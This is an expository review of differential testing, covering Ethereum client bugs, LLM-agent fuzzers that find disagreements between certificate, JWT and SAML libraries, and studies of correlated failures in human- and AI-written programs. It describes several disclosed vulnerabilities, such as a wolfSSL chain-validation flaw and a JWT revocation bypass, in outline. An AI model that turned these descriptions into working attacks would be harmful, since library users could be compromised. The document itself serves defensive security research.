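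Geth handled its next serious bug more openly. According to Geth's *Minority split 2021-08-27 post mortem* (2021), the team announced on 18 August 2021 that a security release was coming and published it on 24 August. The chain split three days later, whereas the earlier silent fix had given operators almost four months to update. Two cases are too few to show which policy is better, but the second supports karalabe's fear of the consequences of an announcement.

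### Whether more implementations make a system safer

Ethereum's developers have encouraged independent clients. If a bug stops one client, nodes running another can carry on. *FuzzyVM* (2021), which introduces another Ethereum fuzzer, credits this arrangement with keeping the network running through the "Shanghai attacks" of 2016. Having a second client also allowed Fluffy to detect bugs in Geth.

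This protection is weaker when most nodes use the same client. In August 2020, about 80% ran Geth and 18% ran OpenEthereum. If someone had triggered the copying bug before the fix, most of the network might have computed the same wrong state. The correct minority would have gained little, because a node is useful only on the chain that others follow. The Block's *Ethereum's consensus bug chain split revives the specter of network centralization* (2020) describes a similar weakness in how many applications depend on a few service providers.

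Fluffy would miss a bug shared by the Ethereum clients it compares. Yang, Kim and Chun knew of no bug that had occurred in more than one client, but they still recommended fuzzing more clients and older versions. They thought checking clients against the specification would be a more fundamental remedy, but slower and more laborious. *SpecTrum* (2026) uses the specification to guide differential fuzzing of Ethereum's consensus clients, the programs nodes use to agree on new blocks.

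Each additional implementation can disagree with all the existing ones. Two implementations form one pair, five form ten, and *n* form *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The HTTP Garden's 12 proxies and 32 origin servers form 384 proxy-server pairs, but fewer are distinct because some servers share a parser. Kallus and colleagues expect fewer attacks that exploit such disagreements on HTTP/2 and HTTP/3, partly because those protocols have fewer implementations.

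Even in a network with only one client, different versions could conflict, as Geth's did, and so could copies of the same version on different machines. A commenter on karalabe's post-mortem recalled that nearly all Bitcoin nodes once read signatures with the OpenSSL library, yet a rare kind of signature could have split Windows and 32-bit nodes from the rest.

Whether a second implementation helps also depends on how the implementations are connected. Ethereum nodes run in parallel, so a sound client can keep going when another fails. A proxy and an origin server work in sequence, so a second implementation provides no backup. It also adds another point where two readings can differ, unless it cleans up what it forwards, as HAProxy now does with leading zeros.

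## AI agents that search for disagreements between libraries

Each fuzzer described so far works on one kind of message, because people wrote its rules for changing that kind of message. The HTTP Garden's fuzzer, for example, can't produce a certificate. Large language models have learned about many protocols from their training text, so researchers now use them to generate tests.

*Hallucinating Certificates* (Paracha, Posluns and colleagues, 2026) describes MLCerts, a method that uses language models to write certificates as readable text. Such models often produce output with the right form but nonsensical content, which is useful for testing because it requires certificates that a library can read but should reject. The paper tested MLCerts on five TLS libraries and recorded only whether each library accepted or rejected a certificate, so there were 30 possible combinations of results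 in which the libraries disagreed. MLCerts produced 26 of them, transcert 20 and frankencerts 2.

Chai, a system Villa and colleagues published in June 2026, gives the model a larger role. An AI agent decides what to try next based on how the libraries responded to its last message.

### The search loop

Chai tests three kinds of security message. Besides X.509 certificates, it covers JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short signed strings that often serve as proof that a user has logged in, and SAML messages, signed XML documents in which a login service vouches for a user to other applications. The search runs as follows:

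1. The agent starts from a valid message and proposes a list of changes. It picks each change from a fixed catalogue and fills in the details.
2. An ordinary program, called the builder, makes the changes and handles the encoding and signing.
3. Every library judges the same bytes.
4. The system stores the verdicts. If some libraries accept the message and others reject it, Chai schedules further tests that try to turn the split into something more serious.
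5. Before the next proposal, another agent searches an index of past vulnerabilities in these libraries for relevant patterns.

The builder computes lengths and signatures so that the agent doesn't have to. SemFuzz had already shown that such a split helps, since far more of its messages were well formed when the model only named the fields to change.

Many searches run in parallel, and without coordination they tend to converge on a protocol's best-known attacks. Chai therefore divides the work into units, each combining an aim, such as getting around a signature, with one type of change. A search must reserve a unit before it proposes anything. Chai first tries every unit once. After that, it scores each unit by the new behaviour it has produced, ignoring repeated results, and adds a bonus that grows the longer the unit goes untried. It assigns the highest-scoring unit next.

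### What the agent supplies and what the libraries prove

The agent's knowledge of a protocol determines which messages Chai tries, but not whether the libraries disagree. If the agent misunderstands SAML, it will probably just waste a test. If the libraries do disagree, anyone can confirm this by sending them the same bytes, without trusting the agent. There is no such check when a model judges outputs from its own knowledge. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a research review, warns that such a model can be wrong with no sign of the error.

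This evidence proves only that a discrepancy exists. Chai also uses a model to sort discrepancies and drops those that seem to have no effect on security, so a sorting mistake could hide a real flaw. A person reviews every report before it goes to a developer, which protects developers from false reports but doesn't recover flaws the system has already dropped.

### Results against other generators

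On certificates, Chai found 147 distinct outcome vectors from 1,500 inputs and cost $52.50. MLCerts, the strongest of the other methods, found 73 from about 500,000 inputs. Villa and colleagues say Chai cost a tenth as much as MLCerts and needed a thousandth as many inputs, but their figures give about 1/330 for the inputs. The costs cover only AI models and graphics processors, not the ordinary computing time needed to run the libraries.

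| Message type | Libraries in Chai | Distinct differences found by Chai | Found by no other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 | 13 | 147 | 132 |
| JWT | 23 | 50 | 39 |
| SAML | 11 | 17 | 12 |

Chai therefore finds additional disagreements as well as reaching the same ones sooner. But MLCerts found 43 certificate vectors that Chai missed, so a tester who has the resources for both methods has good reason to run both.

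For JWT and SAML, the comparison included a simple fuzzer that used Chai's builder without the agent. It found fewer differences than Chai, which suggests that the agent's choices account for at least part of Chai's lead. The choice of model mattered less. Villa and colleagues tried four models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Each found differences in all three message types for tens of dollars, and none was best at all three.

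### Why a small accepting minority is useful

Counting outcome vectors treats all disagreements alike, but Villa and colleagues most value those where only a few libraries accept an input, because these point to a flaw in just those few. If those libraries are wrong, they have accepted something they should have rejected. When eleven of twelve libraries accept an input, the one that rejects it is most likely too strict, which may break connections but seldom lets an attacker in.

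Messages that only a few libraries accept are hard to produce because they have to break a rule that most libraries enforce and still pass all the other checks in the few that don't. MLCerts mostly produced fairly even splits between libraries that accepted a message and libraries that rejected it, while Chai's results covered the whole range, including many messages that only a few libraries accepted.

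Counting how many libraries accept an input can be misleading if some of them share code. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) reports that LibTomCrypt and CryptX both accepted an RSA signature block that lacked its required first byte, while every other tested library rejected it. CryptX uses LibTomCrypt for its cryptography, so both acceptances came from the same bug.

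### The certificate that wolfSSL forgot to remove

Chai's most serious finding was in wolfSSL, in a function that imitates one of OpenSSL's so that programs written for OpenSSL can use it. The program passes in the certificate it wants to check and the roots it trusts. It also passes in any intermediates, the CA certificates that link the two. These usually come from the other party, so wolfSSL can't trust them yet. For each intermediate, the function should do the following:

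1. Add it temporarily to the list of trusted issuers.
2. Confirm that it signed the certificate below it.
3. Remove it from the list.
4. Check that the chain leads to a trusted root.

The function sometimes failed to carry out step 3. It identified the certificate to remove by its subject key identifier, an optional label. If an intermediate certificate had no such label, the function found no match and left it on the list. An attacker could therefore create a CA without the label, which the function would treat as trusted in step 4, and use it to sign a certificate for any name without stealing a key.

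Chai also found a flaw in how the same function handled very long chains. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11999* (2026), the function stopped after a set number of certificates (100 by default) and reported success if the last link it had checked was sound, even though it had not reached a trusted root.

These flaws affected only some of the programs that use wolfSSL, though Villa and colleagues stress that its TLS code runs on billions of devices. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11310 Detail*, the leftover certificate endangered only programs that were built with the OpenSSL compatibility option and called this function with intermediates from outside. Examples include programs that check signed firmware or email. The library's normal TLS handshake was safe.

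Version 5.9.2 fixed both flaws. The Chai study reports the developers patched them within hours, but wolfSSL's own list gives fix times of ten days for the leftover certificate and one day for the long chains.

### Coding agents that read the source

Most AI systems that look for vulnerabilities read a program's source code. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently audited wolfSSL and reported neither flaw. For a more direct comparison, Villa and colleagues gave wolfSSL's code to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and asked them to find a flaw in its certificate validation. Some runs included a hint, either the name of the vulnerable file or a particular commit (a recorded change to the code).

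| Agent and hint | Found the long-chain flaw | Found the leftover-certificate flaw | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no hint | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | $2.15 |
| Claude Code, file | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | $6.22 |
| Claude Code, commit | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | $3.90 |
| Codex, all three conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | $2.60 to $3.83 |

These figures come from the study's results table. In the study's text, Claude Code is reported to have found the long-chain flaw in seven of ten runs without a hint, but the table lists that count under the runs where the hint named the file.

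Chai found the long-chain flaw for $2.05, and Claude Code found it every time without a hint for about the same money. Chai did better on the leftover certificate, which it found for $1.07 and Claude Code found in only one of 30 runs. Finding it by reading the source requires thinking of an intermediate certificate with no label, then noticing that the removal code will not match it. Chai only needed to send such a chain and see that wolfSSL accepted it while other libraries did not.

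The comparison favours Chai because it uses two flaws that Chai had already found, so it can't show which flaws a coding agent would find and Chai would miss. wolfSSL's list includes another serious flaw in the same function, which Calif.io found in collaboration with Anthropic and its Claude model. That flaw let anyone with an ordinary website certificate forge a certificate for another name, and wolfSSL fixed it one release earlier.

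### Confirmed flaws and findings still under investigation

The study reports that Chai found over 100 vulnerabilities, a total that combines two kinds of result. It lists 16 flaws in libraries: five in certificate validation, ten in JWT libraries and one in a SAML library. The researchers confirmed all 16 themselves, and the libraries' maintainers have acknowledged the five certificate flaws.

The rest are possible flaws in applications that use the libraries. To find these, Chai starts from a check that one library omits and others perform. It looks up which projects depend on that library, using a map built from 50,000 important open-source repositories. An agent then reads each project's code to see whether it relies on the missing check, and tries to demonstrate an attack. Villa and colleagues shortlisted 300 projects this way. The first audits produced a demonstration for 159 of them,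 and the researchers were still examining these results when they published.

Each report takes two to five hours of human work, so reports on all 159 would take roughly 300 to 800 hours.

### How a permitted difference becomes a flaw

Chai's search through applications depends on how it classifies discrepancies. It has four classes:

- Vulnerability: an attacker who can send messages, but has no signing keys, can defeat a security check.
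- Security bug: the library breaks the specification, but an attack would need something more, such as an unusual configuration.
- Ambiguity: the specification leaves room for the behaviour, or the library's maintainers chose it deliberately.
- Non-actionable difference: the disagreement has no effect on security.

A widely used PHP library for JWTs had a security bug in its audience check. A token can name its audience, the service it is meant for, but if that field was malformed, a token for one service could pass the check at another. To exploit this, an attacker would have to get a trusted signer to issue such a token.

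Most differential testers discard differences that the specification permits, but Chai searches for applications that these ambiguities could harm. One example is how JWTs encode signatures as text. Each character encodes 6 bits, so a 32-byte (256-bit) signature needs 43 characters, which hold 258 bits. Libraries that ignore the two spare bits decode four different final characters to the same signature. For example, if the correct text ends in A, they also accept B, C or D. Strict libraries reject these alternatives, but at least one library accepts them deliberately to stay compatible with existing tokens.

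The lenient reading does no harm until an application assumes that each token has only one spelling. Villa and colleagues found such an application, an open-source system that lets a language model look up documents. When a user logged out, the system added the text of the user's token to a revocation list. Someone with a copy of the token could change its last character, and the new text would not be on the list. The library would still accept the signature, so the token worked until it expired. The researchers confirmed this on a running copy of the system.

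Another ambiguity is that the SAML specification doesn't define which part of the system must stop an attacker from resending a captured login message. A valid signature shows that a message is genuine, but not that it is new, so some part of the system has to record which messages it has already accepted. Some libraries keep this record, while many leave it to the application.

In a widely used identity service, the SAML library relied on the service to record which login messages had already been used. The service did so for one login method but not another, and the applications behind it couldn't check for reuse because they never received the messages. An attacker who captured a user's message could therefore log in with it repeatedly.

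### Drawing tests from the specification

*CornerCase*, also from 2026, uses the language model GPT-5 to find rules to test. The model reads an RFC one section at a time and copies out each sentence that restricts what a program may receive. Then it writes tests that barely satisfy or barely break each rule. For example, the email protocol SMTP requires servers to accept the recipient `postmaster` without a domain. The model tests that name, and also `postmaste` and `postmaster@`, which servers should reject.

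The researchers ran the tests on 38 implementations of five protocols. They also tried giving the model a whole RFC and asking for tests in a single request. (DNS is the system that looks up domain names, and BGP is the protocol that networks use to exchange routes.)

| Protocol | Single request: tests | Single request: disagreements | Full method: tests | Full method: disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
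| SMTP | 25 | 20 | 630 | 526 |
| DNS | 20 | 11 | 213 | 156 |
| BGP | 12 | 2 | 98 | 64 |
| HTTP | 27 | 13 | 757 | 297 |
| QUIC | 20 | 0 | 328 | 16 |

The study reports up to 22 times as many disagreements, though these figures give 26 times for SMTP and 32 for BGP. Much of the gain comes from writing more tests. About four in five SMTP tests caused a disagreement under either method, and for HTTP the share fell from 48% to 39%. The model wrote at most 27 tests when given a whole RFC at once, but kept writing new ones when it worked through the rules one by one. A fairer comparison would have repeated the single request until it produced as many tests.

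The 1,059 disagreements led to 42 bug reports. Developers have acknowledged 26 of the bugs and fixed 18. One fixed bug was in the web server h2o. When a client requested an address containing an encoded null byte, h2o redirected it to an equivalent address, which could cause a redirect loop. Another was in the mail-testing tool Mailpit, which let a client start a second message before finishing the first.

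The method can't yet test rules that the RFC only implies. One such rule, which the Heartbleed bug violated, is that a message's stated length must match the length of the data it contains.

*Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* (Wei, Chi and colleagues, 2025) also used agents to write tests from the specifications of three routing protocols. The 4,632 tests covered 41 known bugs in the routing software FRRouting, while the tests in current national standards covered 11. Because these bugs were already known, the counts measure the tests' coverage, not their ability to find new bugs.

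### Results with newer models

Newer models still benefit from a fixed method. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, the study of gaps in mobile network specifications, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 whole specifications and let them choose how to search. Of the 530 gaps they reported, 244 were genuine. Another 185 were places where the specification deliberately allows freedom, which the models mistook for omissions.

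The researchers' own system asks a model narrow questions about what a program should do in each state. With the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it proposed 197 gaps. Two experts, or a review of two implementations' code, supported 185 of them. The two sets of findings were checked differently, so their success rates are not strictly comparable. But the larger models also missed gaps. Claude Opus 5 fully identified only 14 of a sample of 36 gaps that the narrower questions had uncovered.

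Language models also write protocol software, and their code doesn't always follow the rules they know. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models which security checks an implementation needs, then attacked programs the same models wrote. Fourteen models wrote 42 DNS resolvers, programs that look up the addresses of websites. Thirteen of the models had named a particular check as necessary, but none of the resolvers included it. Comparing the resolvers only with one another would not have revealed the missing check.

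## Whether independent implementations fail independently

Human programmers repeat one another's mistakes, as the AI models did in their DNS resolvers, and how often they do so limits what differential testing can find. Researchers first measured this because of N-version programming, a method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, the system runs the versions at once, and a voter selects the output that most of them give. Airbus used a two-version form of this method in the slat and flap controls of its A310, as did Swedish State Railways around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

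Calculations of how much voting would help usually assumed that the versions failed independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The programs were for an imaginary missile defence system. Each read a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and determined whether to launch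 an interceptor.

Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests. Each run produced 241 results, including intermediate values, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

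The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Independent programs also fail together now and then, so Knight and Leveson worked out how often chance alone would cause it. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that none of the 27 fails on a given input is

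P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

The probability that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 terms, one for each program failing while the other 26 succeed. The probability of a coincident failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁. The paper does not give the expected count, but its failure rates imply about 126 coincident failures in a million tests if the programs fail independently, a tenth of the number observed. The observed count is *z* = 100.51 standard deviations above the expected one, and 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

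One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. One of their programs failed 231 times because of this mistake and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail.

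Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail this way.

Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical calculation. The specification does not seem to be the cause, since researchers had used it in an earlier experiment and corrected its ambiguities. The teaching at one university cannot explain the result either, because all the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities.

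### Criticism and reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, and from his former students. They called the programming process casual and objected to the "classroom programmers". They also said the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

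In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis himself had described it, and that their critics had also used students. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program written by a student with none.

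Knight and Leveson also argued that the critics' latest experiment had left less room for diversity than their own, because its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, while their six-page specification described only what the program should do. The critics had also counted identical faults in the code, which does not show how often programs fail together. Knight and Leveson had found that faults with no apparent connection could also make programs fail on the same inputs. A team led by NASA later rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently as well, using 20 programs written under a process close to the one the critics recommended.

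In the experiment, majority voting in groups of three programs still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001.

Later experiments partly support the critics. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a flight control project with stricter rules for handling questions about the specification. Its programs had fewer faults in common, and a vote among three of them failed about 13 times less often than a single program, compared with about four times less often in the NASA experiment. A careful process can reduce shared mistakes, but no experiment in Bishop's review justifies assuming that versions fail independently.

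### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

A 1985 model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explains how programs can fail on the same input even if their programmers never communicate. It covers all the programs that different people might have written from one specification. For any input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that fail on it, so θ is near 0 for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

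Now pick two of these programs at random. On a particular input, each fails with probability θ(*x*), and since their authors worked separately, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The independence assumption gives only E[θ]², which is correct if every input is equally hard and too low otherwise.

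Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on all the others. The average program then fails on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.001² = 0.000001 of inputs. But both can fail only on the hard 1%, and the probability that both fail on one of those inputs is 0.1² = 0.01. They therefore fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all inputs, a hundred times more than independence would give. If one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that a second program also fails on it is 10% instead of 0.1%.

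The effect on voting is similar. In this example, at least two of three programs fail on 0.00028 of inputs, so a majority vote fails about 3.6 times less often than a single program. If the programs failed independently, it would fail more than 300 times less often.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that come from different processes, such as teams using different languages or methods. What one process makes hard, another may make easy. With a separate θ for processes A and B, the formula becomes

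P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two processes tend to produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if A's programs fail only on a particular 1% of inputs and B's only on a different 1%, a program from A and a program from B never fail together.

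Bishop reports a case of negative correlation among three programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. Some pairs of faults affected the same yes-or-no output, but the wrong value was always 1 in one program and always 0 in the other, so whenever one was wrong, the other had to be right. The same would hold for two certificate libraries if one made mistakes only by accepting bad certificates and the other only by rejecting good ones, and comparing them would expose every mistake either made.

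A program's structure can also make failures coincide. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of ten conditions is true. An error in one condition affects the alarm only when the other nine are false. If that happens for 5% of inputs, two programs with unrelated errors will both fail only within that 5%, and they will fail together about 20 times as often as independence predicts. The missile program contains many steps of this kind, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case. Certificate validation has a similar structure, because one failed check leads to rejection whether or not the other checks work.

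### The faults that comparison leaves behind

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, includes an analysis by Susan Brilliant and Knight of what these shared failures mean for testing. They compared differential testing, which they called comparison testing, with testing that uses an ideal oracle that recognises every wrong output.

The result depends on what they called the overlap ratio, *r*. Take all the inputs on which a fault makes its program fail. The overlap ratio is the share of them on which every other program in the comparison gives the same wrong output. Those failures look like agreement, so the tester can notice only the remaining 1 − *r*. In the worst case, finding the fault therefore takes 1/(1 − *r*) times as many tests as it would with an oracle:

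| Overlap ratio | Tests needed, compared with an oracle |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times as many |
| 0.75 | 4 times as many |
| 0.90 | 10 times as many |
| 0.98 | 50 times as many |
| 1 | comparison alone never finds it |

A partial overlap is thus a minor problem for automated testing, since a fuzzer that can run millions of tests can run 50 times as many as an oracle would need. The search often takes fewer tests than the table shows, because the tester may find the other program's fault first, and correcting it exposes the failures it was hiding. If each program has one fault, the two faults overlap, and their non-overlapping parts are equally large, a ratio of 0.9 makes the search only 5.5 times as long.

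If the two programs that forgot the 180° case gave the same wrong results when both failed, and had no other faults, they would disagree on 194 of the 231 inputs the first program failed on, so a tester would find its fault fairly soon. They would agree on the other 37, which are all of the second program's failures, so the comparison would not reveal those failures until somebody corrected the first program.

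Brilliant and Knight found that different faults in the missile programs very rarely caused identical sets of failures, but their failures partly overlapped much more often. Comparing outputs is less able to reveal shared failures in certificate libraries, because two libraries that are wrong about the same certificate must give the same wrong verdict, whereas two missile programs could fail on the same input with different results.

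As comparison testing continues, it removes the faults that make programs disagree and leaves those that make every program fail identically. Brilliant and Knight therefore objected to other researchers' analysis, which assumed that programs disagree more often than they fail identically. That assumption is probably true when testing begins, but is less likely to be true after testers have corrected the faults that comparison can find. After years of comparison, TLS libraries should have fewer faults, but a larger share of those that remain will be common to all of them.

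Ordinary testing can also increase the proportion of faults that come from the specification. In one of the early experiments that Bishop reviews, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification. Such faults are a likely source of shared mistakes because every programmer reads the same text.

A tester can miss more faults by counting only those that a majority vote reveals. In the reactor project, researchers examined all three programs after any disagreement and found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, researchers counted a fault as found only if the majority outvoted the faulty program, and they found 18 of 27 faults in one and 123 of 270 in the other. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure explains part of the gap, since a vote hides any fault that two of three programs share.

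### The same specification in the hands of coding agents

AI has removed the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, the cost of writing everything several times. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Using five agent systems and 23 models, the researchers produced 69 attempts in Pascal, Python and Rust, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

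The agents' programs did not fail independently either. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. Most of these shared failures came from one mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which two of the 15 conditions require. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary for a long, flat triangle. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all of them has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

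Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles, but the circle mistake looks more like a mathematical error. Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent it. In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs.

The study still counts the experiment as a success for voting. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, let each group vote and counted its failures:

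| | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures per million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Much of the threefold improvement in the mean comes from one very bad program. The following arithmetic uses the paper's totals but is not in the paper. The 48 programs failed about 18,600 times in total, and the worst one failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean number of failures per program drops from 387 to about 173, and voting removes only about a quarter of the failures instead of two-thirds.

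The published figures also imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A voting group of three gets those inputs wrong if it contains at least two of the 18, as 5,406 of the 17,296 groups do. These inputs therefore account for a mean of 5,406 × 419 ÷ 17,296, or about 131 failures per group. That is almost exactly the reported mean, so nearly all of the failures that survived voting came from these 419 inputs.

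Voting therefore protected well against a single bad program but poorly against a mistake that several programs shared. Using one good program would have worked better in this experiment. Every program by OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the acceptance tests handled all of the million inputs correctly, but a developer without a reference program could not have known that in advance.

### Whether different models and languages help

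Two studies from July 2026 looked at a wider range of programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared which of the other tests each pair of programs failed. If one program fails three of ten tests and another fails four, by chance they would share 3 × 4 ÷ 10 = 1.2 failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

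This calculation treats all tests as equally hard. Some of the excess may therefore reflect differences in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and not mistakes peculiar to AI. The shared failures reduce the benefit of voting whatever their cause. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote among three 90% and a vote among five 91%. Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how much of the improvement possible under independence these votes achieved:

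| Three programs | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% |
| From different models | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% |
| All from one style of prompt | 41% |
| From different styles of prompt | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, but no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, and the best pair of models reached 97%. The study left out the largest models then available, partly because of cost. The stronger models it tested failed in ways that were less alike, so results for weaker models may exaggerate how similar the failures of stronger ones are.

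Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged. They call this an illusion of diversity. The different failure patterns are still useful to a differential tester, because programs that fail on different inputs disagree, and the tester can trace the disagreement to the misunderstanding they share.

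Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, using a measure closer to differential testing. They counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed, then divided the failure rate of one program by that of the pair. A ratio of 100 means that when one program fails, its partner also fails about once in 100 cases, so comparing their outputs would miss at most 1% of those failures.

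They tested programs written by 14 models and thousands written by people before AI coding tools existed. They discarded the least reliable programs step by step to compare groups with the same average failure rate. The table gives the ratios for two of their three problems. One involves the lengths of a number sequence, and the other involves determining whether one number divides the factorial of another.

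| Problem and failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequence, 0.0001 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factorial, 0.00001 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Like human-written programs, AI-written programs failed together more often than independence predicts, and neither group was consistently better. Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one worked best in both rows, evidently because the two kinds tended to fail on different inputs. For some groups of programs on the number sequence problem, these mixed pairs failed together less often than independence predicts, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for.

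Programming language also mattered far more than in the other studies. On the number sequence problem, at a failure rate of 0.00005, pairing an AI-written program in C++ with one in Java gave a ratio of 44,378, while AI pairs chosen without regard to language gave 4,790. Independent failures would give 20,000. But failure rates this low come from groups in which most programs are perfect, so a few faulty ones determine the result. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining type of fault can inflate the gains.

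The studies may have reached different conclusions about language because they measured different kinds of fault. Using a second language can help with failures that depend on how a language handles large numbers or memory. But a programmer or model with a wrong idea about circles will produce the same wrong answer in Rust as in Pascal. Bishop's review of the experiments with human programmers found little connection between the choice of language and the number of common faults. For protocol software, a second implementation in a different language is more likely to expose a memory error than a misread RFC.

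### Implementations with a common ancestor

All these models and experiments concern programs that different authors wrote from scratch. Many protocol implementations are more closely related. BoringSSL and LibreSSL, for example, inherited every bug in OpenSSL's code at the time they split from it. Comparing the three will not reveal such a bug until someone fixes it or replaces the affected code in one of them.

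Common ancestry also distorts a majority vote. If a tester compares these three libraries with wolfSSL, a bug all three inherited from OpenSSL will outvote the correct result three to one. It makes more sense to give each family of libraries one vote, which in this case leaves a tie that someone has to investigate. Comparing related libraries is still useful because if BoringSSL and OpenSSL disagree, at least one of them has changed since the split, and the change may be a fix that the other needs.

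Implementations' names do not always reveal shared code, as with CryptX and LibTomCrypt, or the three Python web servers that relied on the same standard function. A tester therefore has to check what each implementation depends on as well as where it came from. Implementations with separate code can also share a flaw. In 2014, GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL all lacked the same key usage check.

Programs written by different AI models may fail in similar ways even if they share no code, because the models learned from much of the same public code. Almeida and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for the programs' shared failures, and it could also affect models' direct answers to questions. In an extreme case, all 42 DNS resolvers that Li and colleagues tested lacked the same check. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ was 1 in that sample for any attack that the check would have stopped. A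 43rd resolver from the same models would therefore probably have added nothing, while a single existing resolver that performed the check would have disagreed with all 42.

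## What agreement between AI models is worth

Models can also share mistakes when they answer questions directly instead of writing programs. Researchers need questions with reference answers to measure how often this happens, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the models are right. Most studies therefore use exam questions, or pairs of answers that people have judged. Each result applies only to the models tested, and newer models have since replaced many of those.

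### Why models repeat one another's mistakes

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests several likely causes. The models' training texts overlap, so a false claim that many websites repeat can end up in all the models. Developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers, which may teach different models similar habits. Most models also use the same kind of neural network, the transformer. Developers sometimes train a model on text that another model wrote, and the new model can pick up the older one's mistakes along with its knowledge.

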